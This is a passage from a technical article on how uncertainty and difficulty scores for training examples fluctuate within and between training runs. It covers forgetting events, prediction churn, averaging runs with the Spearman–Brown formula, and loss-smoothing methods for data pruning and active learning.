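| Cross-entropy | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| EL2N | 1.03 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Entropy | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Least confidence | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Margin | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |

Cross-entropy and EL2N use the label, so the direction of the shift matters for them. The other three scores depend only on how far *z* is from zero. For example, a shift from *z* = 0.5 to *z* = −0.5 makes a correct prediction wrong and raises cross-entropy from 0.47 to 0.97, but entropy is 0.66 before and after.

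Differentiating each score with respect to *z* gives its sensitivity to a small shift:

- As before, the probability changes at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest on the boundary. Least confidence changes at the same rate on either side of it, the margin at twice that rate, and EL2N at √2 times that rate.
- Cross-entropy changes at a rate of 1 − *p*, the error on the example.
- The derivative of entropy with respect to *p* is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which equals −*z*. Multiplying by *p*(1 − *p*) gives a rate of |*z*|*p*(1 − *p*). This is zero on the boundary, where entropy is at its peak, and highest at |*z*| = 1.54, where the more likely class has a probability of 0.82.

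| *z* | *p* | Sensitivity of the probability | Of cross-entropy | Of entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.95** | 0.14 |
| −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.82 | **0.22** |
| 0 | 0.50 | **0.25** | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.18 | **0.22** |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

If every logit fluctuated by the same amount, cross-entropy would fluctuate most for misclassified examples, and entropy would fluctuate most for examples at a moderate distance from the decision boundary. Entropy is steadier near the boundary, but this is partly misleading because the predicted class is least stable there.

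These sensitivities matter when a method averages scores or uses them as selection probabilities. A method that takes the *k* most uncertain examples uses only their ranking, and with two classes, entropy, least confidence and margin all give the same ranking. Its selection changes more between checkpoints when more examples lie close enough to the cut-off for a shift in scores to carry them across it.

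As an illustration, take 1,000 examples with *z* spread evenly from −5 to 5, and suppose that by the next checkpoint each *z* has moved by 0.5, half of them up and half down at random. On average, the selections overlap as follows:

| Examples selected | Selected again by entropy | Selected again by cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 500 | 450 | 475 |

Entropy selects examples whose logits are in a band around zero, so an example can leave the selection if its logit rises or falls, while cross-entropy selects every example below one cut-off, so an example can leave only if its logit rises. Small selections change more because a larger share of their examples are near a cut-off. Real logits do not all change by the same amount between checkpoints, so how much the selections overlap depends on the model and the data.

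Jitter also biases the selection. Some examples enter the top *k* only because their logits happen to be near zero at that checkpoint, so the selected examples are typically less uncertain than their scores suggest. In this illustration, the 100 examples with the highest entropy have an average |*z*| of 0.25 when selected and 0.5 at the next checkpoint.

### How much predictions change within one run

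A forgetting event occurs when the model misclassifies a training example that it previously classified correctly. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted these events on three image datasets. They repeated training five times on each and report the share of examples that were learned and never forgotten in any of the five runs:

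| Dataset | Training images never forgotten |
| --- | --- |
| MNIST | 91.7% |
| Permuted MNIST (the same fixed shuffle of every image's pixels) | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.3% |

The CIFAR-10 network misclassified only 4% of test images, but more than two-thirds of the training images did not stay learned in at least one run. Toneva and colleagues checked an image only when it came up in a training batch, so their counts are lower bounds on the number of flips. But training on CIFAR-10 used augmentation, so some flips may reflect a different alteration of the image rather than a change in the parameters.

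To measure how much forgetting random movement alone would cause, they replaced the real updates with shuffled versions of the gradients. Images then had at most two forgetting events, and most averaged less than one. When the network forgot the frequently forgotten images, it also tended to misclassify them by a wide logit margin. This suggests that many forgetting events are more than small shifts across the decision boundary.

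Another of their experiments fits the role of similarity in the derivation. They trained in turn on 5,000 images that a model had never forgotten in an earlier run and 5,000 that it had forgotten at least once, for 20 epochs each. Training on the forgettable images did little harm to accuracy on the others. Training on the unforgettable images caused much more forgetting of the forgettable ones. The forgettable images often had unusual features, so steps on other images probably helped them less.

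Chitta, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Training Data Subset Search with Ensemble Active Learning*, measured agreement between checkpoints on 768,000 ImageNet images. They saved a ResNet-18 network after each of the last 20 epochs, when the learning rate was already a hundredth of its starting value. Any two consecutive checkpoints predicted the same class for only about 58% of the images, and all 20 agreed on 11.7%, although each was right on more than 70%.

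That is very little agreement. Two networks with 71% accuracy and unrelated errors would both be right on 50% of the images. These were also the easier images, because active learning had already moved the more uncertain 40% of the dataset into the training set. But Chitta and colleagues trained with random scaling, crops and flips, and if they also applied these to the images they scored, part of the disagreement would come from the alterations.

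Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, tracked entropy directly and used no augmentation. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, averaged the networks' predictions at each epoch and computed the entropy of the average. They did this for the CIFAR-10 test images and for three related test sets:

| Test set | Mean entropy over training | Mean standard deviation per image after epoch 10 |
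| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.64 | 0.15 |

A typical image's entropy therefore varied by about a quarter to a third of the dataset's mean. Images with low entropy early on stayed stable, so most of the variation was among the uncertain images that a selector would consider. The standard deviations include slow drift as well as jitter, but they were very similar when Şimşek and colleagues used only the epochs after the 50th. A single network would probably vary more, because averaging several networks cancels some of the jitter.

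Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, found the same instability in language models. They tested checkpoints of seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters. On multiple-choice and similar tasks, many answers kept switching between right and wrong long after early training, and larger models were not consistently steadier. Much of this instability is hidden when scores are averaged across tasks. Over the last fifth of the 13-billion-parameter model's checkpoints, the standard deviation was 0.029 for the multiple-choice score and 0.006 for the average over all tasks.

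### Movement of the decision boundary

When logits shift, the decision boundary moves. The training step on the mislabelled bail headline changes the classifier's parameters from (1.5, −1, −1) to about (1.5, −0.81, −0.90). For headlines with two court words, the boundary moves from 2 money words to 1.68, so the trader headline now falls on the "financial" side.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) derive a formula for how fast the boundary moves relative to an example in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*. The speed is the rate at which the logit gap changes at the nearest boundary point, divided by the length of the gap's gradient with respect to the input. For the trader headline, a logit shift of 0.48 divided by a gradient length of 1.80 moves the boundary about a quarter of a word. The same shift moves the boundary further where the gap changes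 more slowly with the input.

One update can move the decision boundary away from some examples and towards others. Xu and colleagues measured this for adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. They updated two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks on one batch each. Of the correctly classified images in the batch that were already close to the boundary, 28.8% ended up even closer for one network and 29.4% for the other. Ordinary training may give different percentages, but its updates can also raise or lower logits.

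*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) tracked the average distance from images to the boundary over 40 epochs of ordinary training on Fashion-MNIST. It estimated each distance by searching for a small change to the image that altered the prediction. The average distance jumped after the first epoch and then declined, even late in training when accuracy was barely changing. Misclassified images were closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and the boundary kept moving towards them. A simpler network trained on MNIST showed a similar but smaller decline.

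The distance to the decision boundary can shrink while the predictions become more certain and their entropy falls. Distance is roughly the logit gap divided by the length of its gradient. If the gap grows from 2 to 4 while the gradient length grows from 1 to 3, the distance falls from 2 to 1.33, but the top probability rises from 0.88 to 0.98. The measured distances may also be too large, since the search can miss a smaller change that crosses the boundary.

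### Jitter and the lasting trend

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the loss of a language model as a river valley. Training bounces between the valley's steep sides while moving slowly down the river at the bottom. A high learning rate makes the bounces larger and the progress faster. When the learning rate drops at the end of training, the bouncing dies down and the loss falls sharply.

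The picture is a conjecture, but Wen and colleagues give some evidence for it. When they averaged the parameters of two checkpoints from the high-rate phase in varying proportions, the loss dipped partway, as it would between opposite sides of a valley. Between two checkpoints from the final phase, the loss fell steadily from the earlier to the later. Recent papers, such as *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026), still build on this picture.

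*Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) models the loss with two parameters as *c*(*y*) + ½*a*(*y*)*x*², where *y* is the position along the river and *x* is the distance from it. Random gradient noise keeps pushing *x* away from zero. For small steps, the variance of *x* settles at a value proportional to the learning rate, and the speed along the river is also proportional to the learning rate. Cutting the rate to a tenth therefore makes checkpoints steadier, but it slows progress tenfold while reducing the standard deviation of *x* only by a factor of about 3.2.

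Scores probably jitter most for the examples that uncertainty sampling prefers. Wen and colleagues describe the training loss as a river valley, where a high learning rate makes the model bounce between the steep sides as it moves along the river. In a simple model of word pairs, they found that the steep sides come from words that are hard to predict, while nearly certain words shape the river. The model learned the predictable words while the learning rate was high and learned the uncertain ones better once the rate fell. Scores from before and after a cut in the learning rate are therefore not directly comparable.

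Even a score with no jitter would go out of date as the model learns. In the experiments by Şimşek and colleagues, most test images had an entropy close to the maximum of 2.30 after one epoch, and the entropy of the easiest images fell quickly over the next few. *Your Pretrained Model Tells the Difficulty Itself* (2025) scored texts by difficulty before training and after each epoch. On SST-2, a two-class set of film reviews, the number of easy texts rose sharply after the first epoch. On the five-class version, SST-5, the number of relatively difficult texts rose instead, possibly because of how the method computes difficulty.

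The trend can also reverse. Ren and colleagues gave 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label. The network predicted the original label for about 10% of these images at the start, and for around 70% at the point where early stopping based on validation accuracy would have ended training. By the end, it had memorised the wrong labels. According to the derivation, this happens because similar images with correct labels have large errors early on, and together they outweigh the wrong label. Once the network fits them, their errors shrink, and training steps on the mislabelled image itself have the larger effect.

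Such an image has a high cross-entropy in the middle of training and a low one at the end, so whether it ranks as hard or easy depends on the checkpoint. Ren and colleagues could see this path for a difficult image only after they took a moving average of the predictions, because the raw predictions were scattered almost everywhere.

A moving average reduces jitter, but it also includes older scores, so it lags behind the trend. Taking the latest checkpoint avoids the lag but leaves all the jitter. (Later sections cover averaging, variation between separate runs, and methods that use the fluctuation itself as a score.)

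In active learning, a score can go out of date within a single batch. The trader headline and the headline with four money words and five court words both have a probability of 0.50, so a selector might send both to the oracle. If the oracle labels the trader headline "financial", one training step of size 0.1 on it shifts the other headline's *d* by 0.95, because their similarity is 19, and raises its probability to 0.72. The other headline is then much less uncertain than when it was selected, but the oracle has already received it.

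## Agreement between training runs and the effect of averaging

A second training run, with a new random initialisation and data order, gives most examples a different score from the first. The more a score depends on the run rather than the example, the less a selector can rely on it.

### Prediction churn

Churn is the share of test examples for which two models predict different classes. Two models can disagree on an example only if at least one of them is wrong, so churn cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained a ResNet-32 network on CIFAR-10 five times with the same settings. Each run classified about 91.7% of the test images correctly, so churn could have been as high as 17%. If the runs had made unrelated mistakes, churn would have been at least 15%. Measured churn was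 8%, so the runs shared many of their mistakes.

They then removed the sources of randomness one at a time. Giving every run the same data order and augmentation left churn at 7.9%, while giving every run the same initial parameters lowered it to 5.7%. Doing both brought it to zero on ordinary processors. On graphics processors, which most people use for training, churn was still 3.7%, because these chips do not repeat their arithmetic exactly and the parameters drifted apart within 100 steps. Fixing the random seed therefore doesn't always make the predictions repeatable, and even when it does, the scores still depend on an arbitrary choice of seed.

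Churn is often larger when the training data also change. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) measured it on nine chemistry datasets in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*. They trained each network on a bootstrap, which is a sample of the same size as the training set, drawn from it with replacement. Two bootstraps share about 40% of the original examples. Two such networks disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test predictions, while their accuracy differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points.

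Accuracy can change little even when many predictions flip, because flips from right to wrong offset flips from wrong to right. On BACE, a two-class dataset of drug-like molecules, two networks disagreed on about 39 of the 242 test predictions, but their accuracy differed by only about 4 molecules. One network must have been right on roughly 22 of the disputed molecules and the other on roughly 17.

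*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) models each test image as a biased coin, flipped once per training run. One CIFAR-10 image was classified correctly in 36.2% of 60,000 runs, so if two runs were chosen at random, exactly one would get it right about 46% of the time. After full training, errors on different images are close to independent, so most of the variation cancels when accuracy is averaged over thousands of images. This averaging doesn't help with selecting training examples, because each example has to be judged separately.

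Prastalo and Jablonka also tested how churn affects selection. Retrained models each chose the ten most promising molecules for the next experiment, and two models' lists shared about one to seven molecules, depending on the dataset. Entropy only partly indicated which predictions would flip. Disagreement with one extra retrained model was a better indicator on every dataset, and the 30% of molecules with the most disagreement included 58% to 100% of the flips.

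### How well scores agree between runs

Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained a ResNet-20 network 40 times on CIFAR-10 and compared several scores for every training image, including EL2N, GraNd, average loss and the number of forgetting events. Most of these scores varied more from run to run for harder images.

Easy images had steadier scores, but their ranks still moved, because thousands of them have nearly the same score and a small change carries an image past many others. Kwok and colleagues averaged each score over five runs, averaged it again over five different runs, and compared the two rankings:

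| Comparison of two five-run averages | Difference, depending on the score | In a dataset of 50,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median change in an image's rank | 3% to 10% of the dataset | 1,500 to 5,000 places |
| Images that change sides when the ranking is cut in half | 5% to 20% | 2,500 to 10,000 images |

Combining different scores did not make them more stable between runs. A single component, weighted almost equally across the scores, accounted for about 85% of their variation, so they mostly measure the same kind of difficulty. But when Kwok and colleagues used this component as a score, it was about as unstable as a typical individual score. One likely reason is that scores from the same run share that run's random variation. For example, EL2N and GraNd tended to rise and fall together from run to run.

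Toneva and colleagues had earlier found much closer agreement. Their counts of forgetting events on CIFAR-10 had an average correlation of 0.892 between single runs, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. They trained their network from scratch, so fine-tuning a pretrained network on a small dataset may not produce the same agreement.

Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, studied fine-tuning on 2,064 retinal scans and 11,788 photographs of birds. They used ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and DeiT-Small, a transformer. After every epoch they checked which training images the network classified correctly, and fitted a curve to estimate how quickly it forgot each one. The table gives the correlation between two runs' rankings by this forgetting rate:

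| Images | Network | Different training split in each run (3 runs) | Same split in every run (10 runs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retinal scans | ResNet-18 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Retinal scans | DeiT-Small | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Birds | ResNet-18 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Birds | DeiT-Small | 0.35 | 0.37 |

This agreement is moderate, and the score is crude. The fitted curves matched the data poorly, and the network never forgot more than half of the images once it had learned them, so the rate mostly separates images forgotten at least once from those never forgotten. The epoch at which the network first classified an image correctly was more consistent between runs, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.72 when the split was fixed.

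The first version of the same paper reported a correlation of about 0.01 and concluded that changing the seed completely reshuffles which images a network forgets. This result came from matching the images incorrectly. Each seed also produced a different training split, so row 100 was usually a different photograph in each run, but the analysis treated it as the same one. When Daga and Ramu repeated the comparison by row position, they again got values near zero, from 0.002 to 0.137. When they matched the same runs by file name, they got the values in the table's first column of correlations.

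The program had produced no error message or implausible number. Daga and Ramu recommend checking that a run compared with itself gives a correlation of exactly 1. That check would reveal this bug only if the rows of one copy were shuffled first. Otherwise, matching rows by position would pair each row with itself.

Some disagreement between runs comes from measuring the score rather than from training. When the score is a language model's pass rate on a problem, it has sampling error. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), rescoring one fixed checkpoint reproduced about 81% of the apparent disagreement between seeds.

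### When repeated selection runs settle on different boundaries

In active learning, a training run also determines which labels the next model learns from, so an early accident can affect every later round. *Investigating the Consistency of Uncertainty Sampling in Deep Active Learning* (Penzel, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) analyses this for a classifier on a line. "Consistency" means that the estimated boundary approaches the best one as labels accumulate. Despite the title, neither the proof nor the experiments involve a neural network. Penzel and colleagues argue that the result is relevant to deep learning because a network's output layer resembles a logistic regression.

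The classifier averages the labelled examples of each class and puts its boundary midway between the two averages. Suppose three "other" headlines have an average score of 200 on the earlier scale of financial vocabulary, and three "financial" ones have an average of 600. The boundary is at 400, so uncertainty sampling selects a headline with a score of exactly 400 for labelling. If the label is "financial", the "financial" average falls to (3 × 600 + 400)/4 = 550 and the boundary moves to 375. If the label is "other", the "other" average rises to 250 and the boundary moves to 425.

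Either way, the two averages move closer together. Penzel and colleagues prove that the gap between them shrinks to zero, so the boundary always settles, though not necessarily in the right place. If the classes overlap and the best boundary is at 371, a series of "other" labels can push the lower average above 371. Because the averages never move back, the classifier can then no longer reach the best boundary, however many more labels it gets.

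In 10,000 simulated runs, each starting with three examples per class, uncertainty sampling was slightly better than random selection for the first few labels when the classes overlapped. After that, its boundaries varied more between runs, and the variance levelled off above zero because different runs had settled on different boundaries. With random selection, the variance kept falling towards zero. When the classes did not overlap, uncertainty sampling did better. Selecting from a pool of 25,000 examples gave nearly the same results as generating each example exactly at the boundary.

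This failure depends heavily on the classifier, which treats the selected examples as typical of their class. A logistic model doesn't compute class averages, so the proof doesn't carry over directly. For neural networks, *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (2024) cites earlier findings that an actively selected training set transfers poorly even to another initialisation of the same model. The benchmark repeats every experiment 50 times with different random seeds because a result from one seed might not hold for another.

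### The averaging formula

An example's score in one run is *T* + *e*, where *T* is the part due to the example and *e* is the part due to the run. Averaging the score over several runs cancels part of *e*.

1. Let the variance of *T* across examples be *A* and the variance of *e* be *B*. If the errors in different runs are unrelated, the correlation between two runs is *r* = *A*/(*A* + *B*), which is also the share of the variance that belongs to the examples.
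2. Averaging over *n* runs leaves *T* unchanged and reduces the variance of the error to *B*/*n*.
3. The correlation between two such averages, each from its own *n* runs, is therefore *A*/(*A* + *B*/*n*).
4. Dividing through by *A* + *B* turns this into *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula and use it to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when they add questions. *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* shows that reliability approaches 1 at this rate for randomly drawn questions, even if the questions measure several abilities.

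With a between-run correlation of 0.45, five runs give 5 × 0.45/(1 + 4 × 0.45) = 2.25/2.80, or about 0.80, and ten runs give 4.50/5.05, or about 0.89. The next table starts from the range that Daga and Ramu found and from the higher figure for forgetting events:

| Runs averaged | *r* = 0.37 | *r* = 0.45 | *r* = 0.59 | *r* = 0.89 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
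| 2 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Toneva and colleagues split ten runs into two sets of five and added up the forgetting events in each set. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.976 between the two totals, which is what they measured.

These figures are correlations between one average and another. The correlation between an average and *T* is the square root of the corresponding figure. When *r* is 0.45, it rises from 0.67 for a single run to 0.90 for five runs and 0.94 for ten.

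Two rankings with a correlation of 0.80 still disagree on many selections. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, the share of examples that fall in different halves of the two rankings is arccos(*R*)/π, where *R* is the correlation between the rankings. When single runs correlate at *r* = 0.45, that share is 35% for single runs, 20% for averages of five and 15% for averages of ten. Under the same assumption, the 5% to 20% that Kwok and colleagues measured with five runs corresponds to single-run correlations between about 0.46 and 0.94. The low figures from fine-tuning and the high one from forgetting events are therefore both plausible, and the amount of averaging needed depends on the score.

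*How many days are needed?*, a study of activity trackers, sets out the assumptions behind the formula for repeated measurements in general. The errors must average zero, be unrelated to *T* and to each other, and have the same variance for every example. Training runs break the last assumption because the scores of hard images vary more between runs. The formula therefore describes the dataset as a whole but overstates the precision of hard examples' scores. An example whose score has three times the usual standard deviation needs nine times as many runs to reach the same precision. The formula is for ordinary correlations, so it is only approximate for rank correlations such as Daga and Ramu's.

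### The cost of extra runs

Each extra run takes as much compute as the one before but raises the correlation by less. At *r* = 0.45, the first four extra runs raise it by 0.35, the next five raise it by only 0.09, and reaching 0.95 takes 24 runs in total.

Paul and colleagues averaged their scores over ten runs, then tested the pruned datasets on networks with new seeds, so that a subset would not do well just because it suited the networks used to choose it. EL2N takes fairly little computation because those ten runs can stop early. Suppose full training takes 200 epochs and each scoring run takes 20. The ten scoring runs then take as much computation as one full training run. If pruning removes half the data, each later training run takes half the computation, and the savings match the computation spent on scoring after two models. With a score that needs ten complete runs, this takes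 20 models. In active learning, averaging over five networks multiplies the computation in every round by five, though this may still cost little compared with the labels.

The number of runs needed also depends on the checkpoint. In *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling*, Anand, Tan and Minakova (2023) computed EL2N for SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They fine-tuned a small BERT language model ten times and averaged the scores. After six epochs the model had nearly memorised the training set, and many scores were close to zero.

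By about epoch 7, the scores of the easiest half of the examples had a standard deviation of only about 0.0001. A single example's score typically varied by about 0.01 between runs, so an average of ten runs still had an error of 0.01/√10, or about 0.003, which is some 30 times the spread among the easy examples. Shrinking the error to 0.0001 would take 10,000 runs. The true number is probably lower, because 0.01 is an average over all the examples and easy ones usually vary less, but ten runs are still too few to sort the easy half at that point in training.

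At epoch 2 the scores were more spread out. Pruning the easiest examples by those scores did better than random pruning when it removed up to about 25% of the data, and worse when it removed more. This kind of pruning needs precise scores for the easy examples, because the cutoff for the easiest quarter falls in the middle of the easier half. The order of the easy examples doesn't matter when selecting only the hardest tenth.

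### Several checkpoints from one run

Saving ten checkpoints from one run takes far less compute than training ten networks, but the checkpoints' errors are related because they share an initialisation and most of their training history. Averaging them reduces the variation from one checkpoint to the next but does not remove effects specific to that run.

As an illustration, suppose 45% of the variance in a single score belongs to the example, 40% to the run and 15% to the checkpoint. Two averages from separate runs would then agree as follows:

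| Scores in each average | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| 1 checkpoint from 1 run | 0.45 |
| 10 checkpoints from 1 run | 0.52 |
| 1 checkpoint from each of 10 runs | 0.89 |
| 10 checkpoints from each of 10 runs | 0.92 |

Even an unlimited number of checkpoints from one run would give only 0.53. Neighbouring checkpoints do slightly worse than the table suggests, because they also share some of their jitter.

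Averaging reduces only the variation from sources that differ between the averaged models, and this also holds for variation from the training data. Prastalo and Jablonka tried averaging a network's parameters over the second half of one run, and averaging the predictions of five networks trained on the same bootstrap. Neither reliably reduced churn between bootstraps. Averaging five networks that each had their own bootstrap reduced it by 40% to 54%, but took five times the computation. They also trained two networks together on different bootstraps, with a penalty for disagreeing. The median churn reduction was 45% compared with averaging two separately trained networks, for about the same computation.

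### Bias that averaging leaves in place

With enough runs, the average approaches *T*, the example's expected score. But *T* is specific to one architecture, training set and stage of training, and it may be a poor measure of how useful the example is.

Changing the architecture alone can shift an image's average score. Kwok and colleagues compared ResNet and VGG networks and found differences in many images' average scores that were too large to be chance. For most of the scoring methods they tested, the scores of just eight images were enough to tell a VGG-16 from a ResNet-20 every time.

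Daga and Ramu's figures allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement would remain without noise. On the retinal scans, single runs of ResNet-18 and DeiT-Small had a correlation of 0.30 with each other. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the two within-network correlations, √(0.446 × 0.588), corrects for the noise in each and gives 0.59. The same calculation for the birds gives 0.48. Even averages over unlimited runs would rank the images quite differently for the two networks, so someone who scores data with one architecture and trains another cannot fix the mismatch with more runs. (On the birds, the two networks also used different batch sizes, which may explain part of the gap.)

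Averaging also preserves errors that every run makes. If the starting set misses a cluster, all the networks trained on it can be confidently wrong about that cluster, and their average will be just as confident. A wrong label that raises an example's EL2N in one run will usually raise it in the others.

A repeatable score can also fail to improve training. Daga and Ramu used their forgetting rates to decide how often to show each retinal scan during training. The most fragile scans were up to 28 times as likely to appear as the least fragile. Accuracy was no better than with uniform sampling. The networks usually relearned a forgotten image within an epoch or two without extra repetitions.

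## Scores built from many checkpoints

Training already computes a loss and a set of probabilities for every example it uses, so recording them takes almost no extra computation. A selector can then smooth an example's history to get a steadier score, or treat the variation in that history as the sign of uncertainty.

### Smoothing the loss

The usual way to smooth a score is an exponential moving average. Each time an example comes up in training, its running score *s* absorbs a fraction of the new loss ℓ:

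*s* ← α*s* + (1 − α)ℓ

The constant α lies between 0 and 1. A loss from *n* updates ago has a weight of (1 − α)αⁿ, so old losses fade gradually and the method stores only one number per example. A larger α removes more jitter but makes the score older. If each loss is a fixed level plus unrelated jitter, the trade-off is as follows:

| α | Average age of the losses, in updates | Jitter left (standard deviation) |
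| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 58% |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 23% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 7% |

The age matters because the model learns some examples faster than others. Suppose one headline's loss is 0.60 and has been falling by 0.05 per epoch, while another's has stayed at 0.90. With α = 0.9, the first headline's score lags its loss by nine epochs, which puts it at 1.05, so the first headline ranks as the harder of the two.

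Cheng, Li and Bian (2025), in *Data-Efficient Training by Evolved Sampling*, try to keep the benefit of smoothing without this delay. Their method chooses examples within each batch:

1. Draw a large batch at random and compute the loss ℓ of each example.
2. Give each example the weight 0.2*s* + 0.8ℓ, where *s* is its running score.
3. Draw a quarter of the batch with probabilities proportional to these weights, and compute gradients only for those examples.
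4. Update *s* with α = 0.9.

If an example has a running score of 0.5 and its loss jumps to 2.0, its weight is 1.7, while a plain moving average would reach only 0.65. The weight equals the updated average plus 0.7 times the amount by which the new loss exceeds the old average, so it favours examples whose loss is rising. It also smooths very little. In Cheng and colleagues' own frequency analysis, about 70% of the fastest oscillations remain.

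They compared it with sampling by the latest loss and with *InfoBatch* (2023), which skips each example of below-average loss with a fixed probability *r*. InfoBatch compensates by multiplying the gradients of the low-loss examples it keeps by 1/(1 − *r*), a form of importance weighting.

| Method | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Time saved | ImageNet-1K, ViT-Large | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
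| All the data | 81.1% | – | 84.4% | – |
| InfoBatch | 80.4% | 28% | 84.7% | 24% |
| Latest loss | 80.5% | 12% | 84.3% | 36% |
| Evolved Sampling | 81.1% | 11% | 84.7% | 26% |
| Evolved Sampling, also pruning 20% of the data each epoch | 80.6% | 31% | 85.0% | 41% |

The CIFAR-100 runs trained networks from scratch, while the ImageNet runs fine-tuned a large pretrained transformer. Evolved Sampling saves less time on the small network because it still computes a loss for the whole batch. The accuracy differences are small for averages of three or four runs, but the time savings on ImageNet are substantial.

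### Smoothing the batch loss

Some training software reports only the average loss of a batch. Object detectors, for instance, add up many partial losses for each image, and extracting a total per image can mean rewriting the library. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Loss Score for Dynamic Data Pruning*, therefore give every example in a batch the batch's average loss and smooth it with α = 0.7. An example that often raises the average should end up with a higher score. The paper's supplement reports an overhead of about a quarter of a second per million examples when the method is combined with InfoBatch.

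However, the score carries little information about any one example. In a random batch of 128, each example has a weight of 1/128 in the average loss, and the correlation between its loss and that average is only 1/√128, or 0.09. Smoothing with α = 0.7 raises the correlation to about 0.21 if losses are otherwise steady. An α of 0.99 would raise it to 0.78, but the score would average losses over about a hundred epochs.

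Zhou and colleagues justify the smoothing by arguing that the other examples in the batch cause fast fluctuations, while an example's own loss changes slowly. But their measurements on CIFAR-100 show that the other examples contribute more at every frequency, including the low ones that smoothing keeps.

Even so, the method works well in practice. Zhou and colleagues report pruning 20% to 50% of examples without loss of accuracy across 14 datasets. Their CIFAR-100 experiments with InfoBatch suggest why:

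| Score given to InfoBatch | ResNet-18 | Hours | ResNet-50 | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (all the data) | 78.2% | 2.46 | 80.6% | 4.10 |
| Each example's own loss | 78.2% | 1.63 | 80.6% | 2.74 |
| Latest batch loss | 77.9% | 1.65 | 79.9% | 2.75 |
| Smoothed batch loss | 78.3% | 1.63 | 80.6% | 2.74 |

The latest batch loss is almost unrelated to the individual example, yet using it as the score lowers accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. Much of the benefit must therefore come from InfoBatch's schedule and gradient correction rather than from the choice of examples. A comparison with InfoBatch using purely random scores is missing. Picking a new random 70% of the data each epoch gave 77.3% accuracy with ResNet-18, but that result did not use InfoBatch's correction.

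### Variation as a sign of uncertainty

Smoothing an error that never goes away only makes it stand out more. Suppose the recorded labels of the three original headlines had these probabilities at five checkpoints:

| Headline | Probability of the recorded label | Mean cross-entropy | Standard deviation of the probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Savings bond, correct label | 0.94, 0.96, 0.97, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
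| Bail, mislabelled "financial" | 0.06, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 | **3.25** | 0.01 |
| Bond trader | 0.30, 0.70, 0.40, 0.75, 0.35 | 0.76 | **0.21** |

If we keep only one headline, mean cross-entropy selects the mislabelled one and variability selects the trader headline. If we keep two, mean cross-entropy selects both of these, while variability selects the trader headline and gives the other two the same score.

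Selecting by variability misses the mislabelled headline because the model confidently predicts the correct class throughout, so the wrong label's probability stays near zero. The same small fluctuation in the logits also changes a probability of 0.5 about five times as much as a probability of 0.05, so variability is partly another measure of closeness to the decision boundary.

The scores depend on the scale. The standard deviations of the cross-entropy are much closer together, at 0.28 for the mislabelled headline and 0.42 for the trader headline, because cross-entropy is most sensitive where the model is most wrong.

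The protection also wears off if the network eventually memorises the wrong label. The probability it assigns to that label then rises from near 0 to near 1, and the example looks very uncertain while this happens.

### Reweighting examples during training

Chang, Learned-Miller and McCallum (2017), in *Active Bias*, used variability to decide how much each example should count. The method trains normally for a "burn-in" period and records the probability of the recorded label each time it uses an example. After that, it weights each example by

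√(*V* + *V*²/(*n* − 1)) + ε

where *V* is the variance of its recorded probabilities and *n* is how many there are. The second term under the root gives the benefit of the doubt to examples with short histories. The constant ε, set to the average of the current estimates, keeps steady examples from dropping out. A simpler version replaces the square root with *p̄*(1 − *p̄*), where *p̄* is the average recorded probability.

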